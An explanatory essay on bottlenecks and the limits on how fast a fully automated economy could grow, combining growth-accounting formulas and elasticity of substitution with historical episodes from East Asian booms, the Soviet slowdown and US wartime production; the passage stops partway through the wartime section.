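# How fast could an automated economy grow? Bottlenecks and the limits on doubling times

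## What does it mean for growth to be bottlenecked?

In the economics of growth, a bottleneck is an input or task whose slow growth holds back total output however fast the others grow. Human labour has long been a bottleneck in industrial economies. Firms can buy more machines and build more factories, but they cannot produce workers, and populations grow by a few per cent a year at most. If machines came to do every task in production (full automation), that limit would disappear and another would replace it. Researchers' estimates of how fast output could then grow differ by more than a factor of ten.

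US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, doubling about every 35 years (Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy using existing US production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. (By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Few economists expect growth that fast. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about US growth, and the median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the experts forecast only about 4%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulate an economy in which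 AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and its growth rate reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

One explanation is that the two camps are answering different questions. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer calculation behind Binder's essay, treats the standard forecast of slow growth as an implicit forecast that full automation will not happen. The survey partly supports this. In its rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many tasks but not all, and economists gave that scenario an average probability of only 14% as the best description of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey. But the scenario already includes robots that perform all tasks in autonomous factories, and Karger and colleagues found that disagreement among experts came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would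 do to the economy, and much less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. So a dispute about economics remains, mostly about bottlenecks.

### Doubling times and growth rates

An annual growth rate compares one year's output with the previous year's. A continuous growth rate, g, compounds at every instant, so that after t years output is e^(gt) times its starting level. Output has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, which gives

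doubling time = 0.693 / g

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. To turn a continuous rate into an annual one, take e^g − 1.

| Growth over a year | Continuous growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years |
| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| 80% | 0.59 | 1.2 years |

The difference between the two rates is negligible at 2% but large at the bottom of the table. A reader who took 0.59 per year to mean 59% growth would understate the year's increase by about a quarter. Growth calculations use continuous rates because they can be added and subtracted directly. For example, if new investment adds to the capital stock at 0.65 per year and wear reduces it at 0.06, the stock grows at 0.59.

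The 30% row marks the threshold that most of this literature uses for "explosive growth". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define it as a year in which real gross world product exceeds 130% of its maximum over all previous years. Using the previous maximum excludes a rapid recovery from a crash. The threshold applies to the whole world, so rapid growth in one country may not meet it. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 80% in a year while every other country stood still, world output would rise by 20%. Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between an economist and an AI researcher, instead defines explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's annual rate, sustained for a decade or more.

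### How reinvestment becomes growth

Capital is the stock of machines, buildings, vehicles, power lines and other things that people have made to produce other things. Labour is the work that people do with it. Depreciation is the share of the capital stock that wears out or goes out of use each year. The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, so a ratio of 2.5 means an economy needs $2.50 of capital for every dollar it produces in a year.

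Suppose an economy produces output Y with capital K and reinvests a share s of what it produces. It adds sY of new capital in a year and loses δK to depreciation, where δ is the depreciation rate. Dividing the difference by K, and writing v for the capital-output ratio K/Y, gives

growth of capital = s / v − δ

Trammell and Korinek (2023) use the same relation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, with A in place of 1/v. In an economy where machines do all the work, they interpret A as "how many machines a machine can build per year".

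Rough US figures illustrate the relation. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion, and US output was about $27 trillion in 2023, so the capital-output ratio was a little above 2.5. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If s is 0.2, v is 2.5 and depreciation is, for illustration, 0.06, capital grows at 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 per year. If the same economy reinvested everything, capital would grow at 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34 per year and double in two years. That is already explosive, but well short of 0.59. Reaching that rate would require a capital-output ratio of about 1.5, so the one-year estimate also depends on getting much more output from each dollar of capital than the economy does now.

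### Why more machines are not enough today

A rich country could physically reinvest half its output now, but it would gain little because v would not stay at 2.5. Ten machinists with ten lathes can make some use of an eleventh when another breaks down or needs a different setting, but they have almost no use for a thirtieth. When the workforce is fixed, each additional machine adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns to capital.

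Consider an economy in which every 1% of extra capital adds a third of 1% to output, in line with the 33% share of income that Trammell and Korinek attribute to capital. If v, the ratio of capital to output, starts at 2.5 and reinvestment rises from a fifth of output to a half, capital at first grows at 14% a year. Output grows only a third as fast, so v rises. When v reaches 8.3, half of all output is just enough to replace the capital that wears out, and growth from accumulation stops. The economy then has six times its original capital but only 1.8 times its original output. Further growth has to come from better methods, especially those that make each worker more productive, which Trammell and Korinek say have advanced at about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

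If the economy can also manufacture its workers, it can build a machinist for the thirtieth lathe. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu explains why returns need not diminish in general. Doubling every input should double output, since one can always set up an identical copy of the existing process. The capital-output ratio (with robots and computers now counted as capital) then stays constant, and the economy can sustain growth at a rate of s/v − δ. Binder further concludes that such an economy would not need new ideas to keep growing. The argument holds only to the extent that *every* input can be reproduced. Land and the best ore deposits cannot be, so a copied factory may have to use worse ones.

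### The elasticity of substitution

How much a scarce input limits output depends on how well other inputs can replace it. The elasticity of substitution measures this by how much firms change their mix of inputs when relative costs change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using about 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity between machines and labour is one half. If firms cannot change the proportions at all, the elasticity is 0.

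The standard formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is labour, a is the weight on capital and σ is the elasticity. As σ approaches 0, output depends only on the scarcer input. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas function used in the worked case above. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that Cobb-Douglas keeps the income shares of capital and labour constant by construction, and that economists adopted the CES form to escape this restriction.

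An example economy has one unit of machines and one unit of labour, with equal weights, and an output of 1. The number of machines then grows while labour stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 units of machines | Output with 100 units | Ceiling on output | Labour's share of income with 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 50% |
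| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none | 24% |

With an elasticity of one half, the first nine extra units of machines get the economy most of the way to its ceiling, and the next ninety add almost nothing. In the data, such a bottleneck shows up as the scarce input taking nearly all the income, as in the last column. An elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling, but output per machine still falls towards zero, so depreciation eventually halts accumulation. Capital can keep growing without more workers or new technology only if the elasticity is above 1. At an elasticity of 2, for example, output per machine never falls below a quarter of its starting value, and capital can keep growing if that quarter is enough to outpace depreciation. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as placing the present elasticity between capital and labour at 1 or lower. For them, the central question about AI is whether it will make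 capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself.

An elasticity is always between two particular things, and much of the dispute is about which two. Full automation makes machines a substitute for people, but it doesn't make robots a substitute for factories, or computer chips a substitute for steel. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to tasks. In their version, a machine can replace a person completely within a task, but the elasticity between tasks is below 1, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

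A calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu shows how much can depend on this choice. In their model, an economy invests partly in conventional capital and partly in digital workers, AI systems that each do the work of one person. They estimate that a digital worker costs about $15,000, based on hardware prices and a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs. By their figures, the US has about $424,000 of capital for each of its 165 million human workers. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if the economy reinvests only a fifth of its output, in line with the historical saving rates of Western countries. But they assume an elasticity of 1 between workers and conventional capital, which lets large numbers of cheap workers make up for a shortage of buildings and equipment.

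Suppose instead that each digital worker needs the same $424,000 of capital as a person does now. Adding a digital worker and its capital then costs $439,000 and yields about $164,000 of output a year. If a fifth of output is reinvested and depreciation is 0.06, the economy grows at about 0.015 per year, no faster than today. If all output is reinvested, it grows at 0.31. Manufacturing workers prevents the decline in growth that a fixed workforce causes, but under fixed proportions, fast growth still requires people to give up most of their consumption or get far more output from each building and machine.

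### Physical output, GDP and GDP per person

The numbers in this dispute do not all measure the same quantity. Binder's one-year doubling time refers to physical output, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and machine tools. He does not convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up final goods and services at their prices, because he expects full automation to upset the prices on which any conversion depends. But physical output is also hard to add up. If a country makes twice as much steel and gives the same number of haircuts, the growth in its total output depends on how much weight each product gets. An economy whose mix of industries is changing therefore has no single physical growth rate. Binder's calculation avoids this problem by describing an economy in which every industry grows at the same rate.

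Erdil and Besiroglu, however, apply their 30% threshold to output as statistical agencies measure it, and Karger and colleagues asked about GDP. Output of steel, machinery and electricity could therefore double within a year, confirming Binder's estimate, while world GDP grew by less than 30%.

GDP per person is total GDP divided by the human population, not counting robots. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) graphs the long American record in these terms, as average income per person from 1870. If population grows by 1% a year, 2% growth per person means about 3% growth in total output, so total output doubles in about 23 years while output per person takes 35. That one percentage point would hardly matter in an economy growing by 80% a year, but it matters a good deal in the historical record, because some of the fastest growth in total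 output came with fast population growth.

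## How fast have economies grown, and for how long?

The fastest growth in output per person that any large economy has sustained for a decade or more is about 9% a year, enough to double output per person in eight years. Japan reached that pace in the 1960s, and China came close between 1991 and 2010. The United States grew faster during the Second World War, but only for about four years, and a few small countries have grown much faster after finding oil. The table compares these episodes with growth at the frontier (the countries with the most advanced technology and highest incomes) and in the world as a whole.

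| Economy | What grew | Growth per year | Duration | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (United States) | Output per person | 2% | About 150 years | 35 years |
| Taiwan, 1962–94 | Output per person | 6.8% | 32 years | 10 years |
| South Korea, 1962–82 | Output per person | 6.3% | 20 years | 11 years |
| South Korea, 1982–91 | Output per person | 8.4% | 9 years | 8 years |
| Singapore, 1968–80 | Output per person | 7.9% | 12 years | 9 years |
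| Japan, 1959–70 | Output per person | 9.0% | 11 years | 8 years |
| China, 1977–91 | Output per person | 7.6% | 14 years | 9 years |
| China, 1991–2010 | Output per person | 8.6% | 19 years, when the data end | 8 years |
| Gabon, 1968–76 | Output per person | 9.3% | 8 years | 7 years |
| World, 1960–75 | Total output | 4.7% | 15 years | 15 years |
| World, 1975–95 | Total output | 3.5% | 20 years | 20 years |
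| United States, 1940–44 | Total output | 15% | 4 years | 5 years |
| Guyana, 2022–24 | Total output | 47% | 3 years | 1.8 years |

The growth rates for East Asia and Gabon come from Pritchett and Summers (2014), *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*. The world figures are calculated from doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses economist Brad DeLong's historical estimates. The US economy grew by about 18% in 1941, 19% in 1942, 17% in 1943 and 8% in 1944, according to the official national accounts. Guyana's economy grew by an average of about 47% a year in 2022–24, according to the International Monetary Fund.

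The last four rows include population growth, so they can't be compared directly with the others. South Korea's population grew by about 2% a year between 1962 and 1982, so its total output doubled in a little over eight years while output per person took eleven. World population growth, also about 2% a year, accounted for roughly two-fifths of the growth in world output when it was fastest. According to a reader's comment on *Hyperbolic growth*, world output grew by around 6% in 1965 and 3.5% by the late 2010s. The post's own figures are lower because they come from a series that makes no allowance for new kinds of goods.

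Nearly all the fast episodes were catch-up growth, in which poorer countries adopted machines and methods already in use elsewhere. Growth at the frontier has been much slower. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. Growth can be faster over shorter periods. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) finds that US output per person grew by 3.9% a year for eight years from 1961. The wartime boom, which began with millions of Americans out of work, is the only case in the table of a frontier economy growing at more than 10% a year.

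It isn't obvious which kind of growth is the better guide to a fully automated economy. Binder's economy can grow without new inventions, and in that respect it resembles South Korea in 1970 more than the United States. But even the precedent for that kind of growth is a continuous rate of about 0.09 per year, and the rate behind his one-year estimate is 0.59, more than six times as high.

Guyana's economy grew by more than 30% a year for three years running and more than tripled its output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls 30% annual growth unprecedented even for developing countries that are catching up fast. That is true of the world as a whole and of every large country, but not of Guyana. Guyana has about 800,000 people, and foreign companies brought in the equipment that pumps its offshore oil. Its boom is therefore poor evidence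 of how fast an economy can grow when it has to make its own capital.

### How long fast growth lasts

Hausmann and colleagues searched the records of 110 countries for growth accelerations between 1957 and 1992. To qualify, a country's output per person had to grow by at least 3.5% a year for eight years, and at least two percentage points faster than before. That output also had to pass its earlier peak, which excludes simple recoveries. They found 83 accelerations, and 60 of the 110 countries had at least one. In any given decade, a typical country had about a one-in-four chance of starting one. The average acceleration added 4.7 percentage points to growth, and a typical one left output almost 40% higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been.

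Fast growth was less likely to continue after those eight years. For 69 of the accelerations, the researchers could follow growth over roughly the next decade. It stayed at 2% a year or more in 37 cases, fell to between 0 and 2% in 16, and turned negative in the other 16. The 2% threshold is low enough that a country whose growth slowed from 7% to 2.5% would count among the 37.

Some of the individual figures are doubtful. The highest growth rate on their list is Haiti's, 12.7% a year from 1990. This is almost certainly a data error, since Haiti spent much of the early 1990s under a military government and a trade embargo, and it does not appear among the fast growers that Pritchett and Summers list from a later edition of the same dataset. Hausmann and colleagues also left out countries with fewer than a million people, which would exclude Guyana. *Good estimation or good luck?*, a student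 dissertation at the London School of Economics, corrected coding errors in their data and failed to reproduce their results in full. However, it focused much more on what causes accelerations than on how long they last.

Pritchett and Summers found that unusually fast or slow growth tends to be followed by growth nearer the average, a pattern called regression to the mean. They compared each country's growth per person in one decade with its growth in the next, for up to 142 countries since 1950. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.36. By their estimates, a country that grows five percentage points faster than average in one decade would be expected to grow only one or two points faster than average in the next. With two decades in between, the correlation was at most 0.15, and in one comparison it was zero. Booms persisted somewhat more than slumps, but Pritchett and Summers still conclude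 that current growth is a poor guide to future growth.

They also list 28 episodes in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth in the period that followed was 2.1%, close to the world average. The nine-year figure depends partly on their method, which cannot detect episodes shorter than eight years and counts a change from one fast rate to another as the end of an episode. Seven of the 28 episodes were also still under way when the data ended. If South Korea's two episodes count as one, the country kept growth above 6% for 29 years. Taiwan did so for 32 years and China for at least 33, during which China's output per person rose about fifteenfold.

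China also provides a test of the method. Pritchett and Summers predicted that if China behaved like other fast-growing countries, its growth per person would fall from 9.7% a year to 5.0% between 2013 and 2023. According to official Chinese figures, growth was a little under 6%. That was a large slowdown, but China avoided the sudden stop that the economists had warned was possible.

*Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026) finds that countries with higher incomes than their investment, population and education would predict also tend to fall back, growing more slowly in later years. By Imam's preferred estimate, falling back near the top accounts for about a third of the convergence in incomes between 1960 and 2019.

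These results give good reason to doubt that any one country will stay far ahead of the others for long. They are much less useful for judging whether average growth could change, because they measure each country against that average. An automation boom that spread across the world would raise the average, and countries would then regress towards a higher mean. We have to look much further back than 1950 to find earlier changes in average growth.

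### The long-run record

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) contrasts the steady growth of the past 150 years with a much longer acceleration. In the data he uses, the growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. A simple curve, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, fits these figures well. If extended, the curve gives infinite output by 2047.

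Davidson doesn't take that date literally, but he thinks the acceleration had a cause that could return. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. From about 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Growth in output per person at the frontier then stopped accelerating and settled at about 2% a year. If AI systems could replace workers and researchers, extra output could go into making more of them, and the old feedback would resume.

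Others see a few abrupt changes instead of one long acceleration. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides two million years of estimated world output into eras, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. In the version he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years in the era of hunting and every 909 years in the era of farming. It would double every 6.3 years once the change to industry was complete. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode arrived and brought a similar increase, he calculates, world output would double in between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes of "days, not years", though he says that the evidence only weakly suggests it. (His separate model of an economy with intelligent machines gives a doubling time of 18 months, according to a reader's comment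 on Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*.)

The estimate in weeks looks precise only because Hanson's three sample ratios happen to be similar. One of the three compares the growth of early human economies with that of animal brains over 550 million years, so only two of the transitions were economic. A simpler version of his model fits the data almost as well and puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

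More recent growth also counts against the version he prefers. Its formula puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when world growth should have been the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. Growth in the years before 2020 was about 3.5% and had been falling since the 1960s. This slowdown is also a problem for the smooth curve. A comment on *Hyperbolic growth* points out that, in earlier history, the world economy was normally growing faster after three doublings. It has doubled about three times since 1965 but grows more slowly now than it did then. *Hyperbolic growth* nevertheless predicts that acceleration will resume, with output doubling every few years at some point in the next 20 to 80 years.

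The older figures are weak evidence for either pattern. Scholars estimate ancient populations from scattered sources, including Chinese and Roman censuses, according to an Open Philanthropy essay on the long-run data. DeLong then converted population into output by assuming that most people lived near subsistence and estimating their income from population growth. So an economic growth rate of 0.03% in 5000 BCE is an estimate of population growth.

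Errors in such figures can greatly change the estimated growth rate. In *Hyperbolic growth*, world output doubles once between the years 0 and 1000. If output in year 0 was twice the estimate, the economy did not grow at all over that period, and if it was half the estimate, the economy grew twice as fast. In the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built an elaborate statistical model of this history doubted that the mathematics added much to informal argument, because the data are so bad.

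### Does the record set an upper limit?

Even without ancient statistics, we can infer that growth per person was close to zero for most of history. People cannot survive below a certain income, and if incomes had always grown at 2% a year, people a few centuries ago would have been too poor to stay alive. Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) takes this argument from Pritchett and uses it in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report. He accepts that growth has accelerated enormously, but he does not think this makes 30% growth plausible.

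Jones's main objection is to how Davidson measures the acceleration. If growth rose tenfold from 0.3% to 3%, another tenfold rise would take it to 30%. But the ratio depends heavily on the starting figure. If early growth was 0.03%, growth has already risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% a year possible. If early growth was zero, the ratio is infinite. In all three cases, growth rose by about three percentage points. Jones concludes that history offers a precedent for a gain of three points, but not for one close to thirty.

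Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive to the starting figure and says he is now less inclined to rely on it. He replies with an imaginary argument between two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. The other objects that growth has risen by only 0.3 points, and that 3% growth would double the economy in 25 years, which sounds absurd. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world output, which would stop anyone from choosing a starting figure close to zero.

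The example shows that Jones's rule would have failed in 1600, but not that the tenfold rule is reliable, because Davidson chose a date from which it works. An economist who applied the tenfold rule in 1900 would have been wrong so far. Average growth has changed too few times to test either rule well. Davidson says only that the tenfold argument is a reply to people who dismiss explosive growth out of hand, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another increase.

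Jones also notes that at 30% growth a year, output per person would rise roughly a thousandfold in 25 years. Income per person in the United States today is about a hundred times what a person needs to survive, so those 25 years would have to produce ten times all the material progress in human history. Davidson answers that much of the earlier progress went into supporting more people and so does not appear in income per person. He prefers to say that growth of 30% would fit a century of progress at 3% into ten years. Jones accepts the point about population and allows that such growth is more plausible for a limited period, perhaps a decade, than for good.

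That concession matters for doubling times because a decade of 30% growth multiplies output by about 14, which is less than four doublings. An economy growing at Binder's rate would grow that much in about four and a half years. Jones's argument about scale therefore limits how many doublings are believable more than how quickly the first few could happen. He has other arguments against rapid growth, including the difficulty of replacing so much equipment and the resistance of owners and workers who would lose out.

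The two also disagree about whether catch-up growth should count. Davidson points out that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which would take 18 years at 30% a year and wouldn't require technologies far beyond today's. Jones replies that this is a different problem from growth at the frontier. Most countries don't make full use of existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or insecure property rights, and he sees no explanation of how AI would fix these. Davidson answers that part of the gap comes from a shortage of skilled labour, which AI could supply.

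In every episode in the record, people did work that machines could not do. The record is therefore good evidence that an economy that still depends on human workers will not grow by 30% a year, at least outside small countries with sudden resource wealth. It is weaker evidence about full automation. If Davidson is right about why growth stopped accelerating, frontier growth has been steady because extra output no longer produces extra workers, and full automation would remove that constraint.

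### Have single industries grown explosively?

Davidson also lists the objection that no part of the economy has yet grown explosively. If production could expand that fast, one might expect at least a few industries to have done it already.

Physical output in some industries has grown by more than 30% a year. US factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled about once a year for four years. Solar power has grown more slowly but for longer. The International Renewable Energy Agency puts the world's solar capacity at about 40 gigawatts in 2010 and nearly 1,900 at the end of 2024, so it grew by about 32% a year for 14 years, doubling every two and a half years. In computing, Benjamin Jones notes that the number of calculations a given sum buys has risen by more than 30% a year.

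When an industry's prices fall, its contribution to GDP grows more slowly than its physical output, and computing prices fell steeply. Jones gives farming as an older example. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of per cent. The objection is therefore mistaken about physical production, but closer to the truth about measured output.

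Even in physical terms, a fast-growing industry is an imperfect model for a fast-growing economy. A solar manufacturer can expand by 30% a year in an economy growing by 3% because it can take a larger share of the available glass, electricity and workers each year, but the economy as a whole has no larger economy to draw on. Hanson similarly observes that processes that grow much faster than the economy are common, and that almost all of them slow down when the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match.

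He suggests that such a process would be visible while still small. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. By this reasoning, an economy about to start doubling every year should already contain some activity growing at that pace. Wartime aircraft production grew that fast for four years, but it relied on workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy. A closer precedent would be a group of industries that supplied most of one another's inputs, including labour, and grew together.

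## What slowed the fastest-growing economies?

For a few decades, East Asia's fast-growing economies had a nearly reproducible workforce, because their factories could hire from farms that had more people than they needed. Each new machine could have a new operator, so returns to investment held up. Once the farms had few workers to spare, investment brought less growth, and other limits began to matter. The Soviet Union and the American war economy met some of the same limits in a different order.

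### Workers from the farms

The economist Arthur Lewis described this pattern in 1954. In his model, a poor country has so many people working on farms that some could leave with almost no loss to the harvest. Industry can hire as many of them as it wants at a wage slightly above what farming pays. The wage stays flat while industry expands, so profits grow, and employers reinvest them in more factories. When there are no more surplus farm workers, wages rise faster, profits shrink and investment falls, as International Business Times explains in a report on China. Economists call this the Lewis turning point.

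Until then, the economy grows according to the same formula as a fully automated one, s/v − δ. If a country invests 40% of its output (s), with a capital-output ratio (v) of 2.5 and depreciation (δ) of 6%, it grows at 10% per year. China's total output grew at close to this rate between 1991 and 2010. After the turning point, each worker has to use more machines, and v begins to rise.

Economists have disagreed about when China reached the turning point. Das and N'Diaye (2013) observed that Chinese wages had risen by about 15% a year for a decade, but more slowly than productivity. Profits were therefore still growing, which they took as a sign that surplus labour remained. The International Monetary Fund paper *Chronicle of a Decline Foretold* (2013) estimated when labour shortages would begin. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *China's Wage Growth* gives that estimate as 2020 to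 2025, but adds that newer wage data pointed to an earlier date. Other researchers thought the surplus had already gone, because rural wages had been rising since 2003 even in the slack seasons, when farms need few workers.

If the early date for its turning point is right, China's boom continued for years after surplus labour ran out, with growth of about 14% in 2007. Japan's boom also outlasted its turning point, which the economist Ryoshin Minami dated to about 1960, just as the country's fastest decade began. So the end of surplus labour did not by itself stop either boom.

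### Did East Asia grow only by adding more inputs?

Economists use growth accounting to separate the growth that comes from extra capital and labour from the growth that comes from using them better:

growth of output = a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour + TFP growth

Here a is capital's share of income. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in inputs doesn't explain, so it includes better methods and any errors in the data.

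Alwyn Young applied this method to East Asia in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995). Singapore's output grew by 8.7% a year between 1966 and 1990, but he put its TFP growth at only 0.2%. In Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, TFP grew by about 2% a year, a respectable but not exceptional rate. Paul Krugman had already used Young's early results to predict a slowdown in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994). Between 1966 and 1990, Singapore had raised the employed share of its population from 27% to 51% and investment from 11% of output to more than 40%. It could not repeat these increases. Doubling the employed share again, for example, would have taken it above 100%. Krugman compared Singapore to the Soviet Union, which had also grown by adding inputs.

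Chang-Tai Hsieh replied in 2002 that market data showed no sharp drop in the return on capital in Singapore, as there should have been if the country had piled up capital without improving its methods. Using wages and returns instead of quantities, he estimated that TFP grew faster than Young's method implied, by more than two percentage points in Singapore and one point in Taiwan. The two methods gave similar results for South Korea and Hong Kong. Richard Nelson and Howard Pack (1999) objected to the accounting itself, arguing that firms could absorb so much new equipment only because they were learning to use it, so it makes little sense to credit the equipment and the learning separately.

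Singapore's later record also counts against the Soviet comparison, since its output per person has more than doubled since 1990. But even on Young's figures, Singapore is a useful precedent for Binder's argument, because its economy grew by almost 9% a year with hardly any improvement in methods. It could not keep adding workers so quickly, but full automation would remove that limit. However, Singapore could import its machinery, which a world economy cannot do.

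### Falling returns, borrowed technology and ageing

If an economy is running short of workers to use its capital, each extra percentage point of growth should require more investment. To show this, the table divides investment's share of output by the growth rate. The figures are approximate and come from national accounts, except for the Soviet figures, which follow US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimates.

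| Economy | Period | Investment, share of output | Growth of total output per year | Investment per point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1961–70 | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Japan | 1975–90 | 31% | 4.4% | 7 |
| South Korea | 1982–91 | 33% | 10% | 3.3 |
| South Korea | 2001–10 | 32% | 4.7% | 6.8 |
| China | 2001–10 | 41% | 10.5% | 3.9 |
| China | 2011–19 | 44% | 7.3% | 6 |
| Soviet Union | 1950s | 20% | 6% | 3.3 |
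| Soviet Union | Early 1980s | 30% | 2% | 15 |

None of these countries slowed because it stopped investing. Japan and South Korea invested nearly as much as before but grew about half as fast, and China invested more but grew more slowly. The last column would rise in any slowdown, though, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of workers was the cause. The total stock of capital is better evidence. Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott found that Japan's capital-output ratio rose from about 1.9 in 1990 to 2.4 in 2000, while the after-tax return on capital fell from about 6% to 4%. China's returns held up for longer. Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Yingyi Qian estimated in 2006 that capital there still earned about 20% a year, despite decades of heavy investment.

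The fast growers were also running out of methods to copy. In a 2012 study, Barry Eichengreen, Donghyun Park and Kwanho Shin found that fast-growing economies typically slowed when income per person reached a little under 60% of the leading country's. They attributed about 85% of the average slowdown to slower TFP growth and very little to weaker investment. But growth accounting also counts a worker's move from an overcrowded farm to a factory as TFP growth, so the 85% includes the effects of both surplus labour and easy copying running out.

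Japan fits the pattern well, since its income was roughly two-thirds of the American level when its growth slowed in the early 1970s. China's income was only about a quarter of the American level when its growth began to fall after 2010. China still had plenty of technology to borrow, so something else must have slowed its growth.

Ageing could partly explain China's slowdown, since the country's working-age population peaked in the early 2010s. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, note that ageing reduces the number of workers and can lower their average productivity, which tends to peak in middle age. But ageing cannot explain Japan's first slowdown, because Japan's working-age population kept growing until the mid-1990s.

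### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union also moved millions of people from farms to factories, and it kept raising investment after the supply of farm workers ran down. By CIA estimates, its capital stock grew by 7 or 8% a year in the 1970s while output grew by about 3%. At those rates, the capital-output ratio rose by about half in ten years.

William Easterly and Stanley Fischer argued in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995) that falling returns to capital explain the Soviet slowdown. They noted that capital had also grown faster than output in Japan and South Korea, but neither economy had stagnated. They concluded that the Soviet economy differed because it had an unusually low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which Martin Weitzman had earlier estimated at about 0.4. With an elasticity that low, output soon approaches a ceiling unless the number of workers also grows.

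The same data also fit a different explanation, in which the elasticity was close to 1 and productivity growth steadily worsened. That would put more of the blame on central planning. The economic historian Robert Allen blames both planning and a shortage of labour. He argues that surplus labour ran out around 1970, and that planners then wasted investment on re-equipping old factories and on costly resource projects in Siberia. Automated workers would have relieved the labour shortage but would not have stopped planners from wasting investment.

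### The 1973 oil shock

Between October 1973 and early 1974, the price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. World economic growth fell from about 6% in 1973 to about 1% in 1975. Japan imported almost all its oil and relied on oil for about three-quarters of its energy. Its economy shrank in 1974 for the first time since the years just after World War II.

Two comparisons suggest that the oil shock was only part of the reason Japan's boom ended. South Korea also had no oil, yet its economy grew by more than 7% in both 1974 and 1975. It was much poorer than Japan and still had farm workers to move into industry and technology to copy. Japan cut its energy use per unit of output by about a third by the mid-1980s, and oil prices collapsed in 1986, but its growth never returned to 10%. The shock probably brought forward a slowdown that was already coming. Still, it shows how much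 damage a shortage can do in the short run when existing equipment runs on only one fuel.

### American war production

The American war economy hit a series of constraints over about four years, and labour was the last. When Germany invaded France in May 1940, 10.9% of American workers were unemployed (Rockoff 2025, *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*). At first the economy was short of factories and machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. Even in December 1941, the government rationed almost nothing except machine tools (Field 2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*).

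The new tools then used metal faster than the mills could make it. *War Production in 1944* (1945), the official account by the War Production Board, the agency that directed wartime industry, sums up the history of war production as "the history of the breaking of bottlenecks." It describes how the shortages moved along the production process. With more metal, factories made more weapons and then ran short of bearings, valves and small motors.

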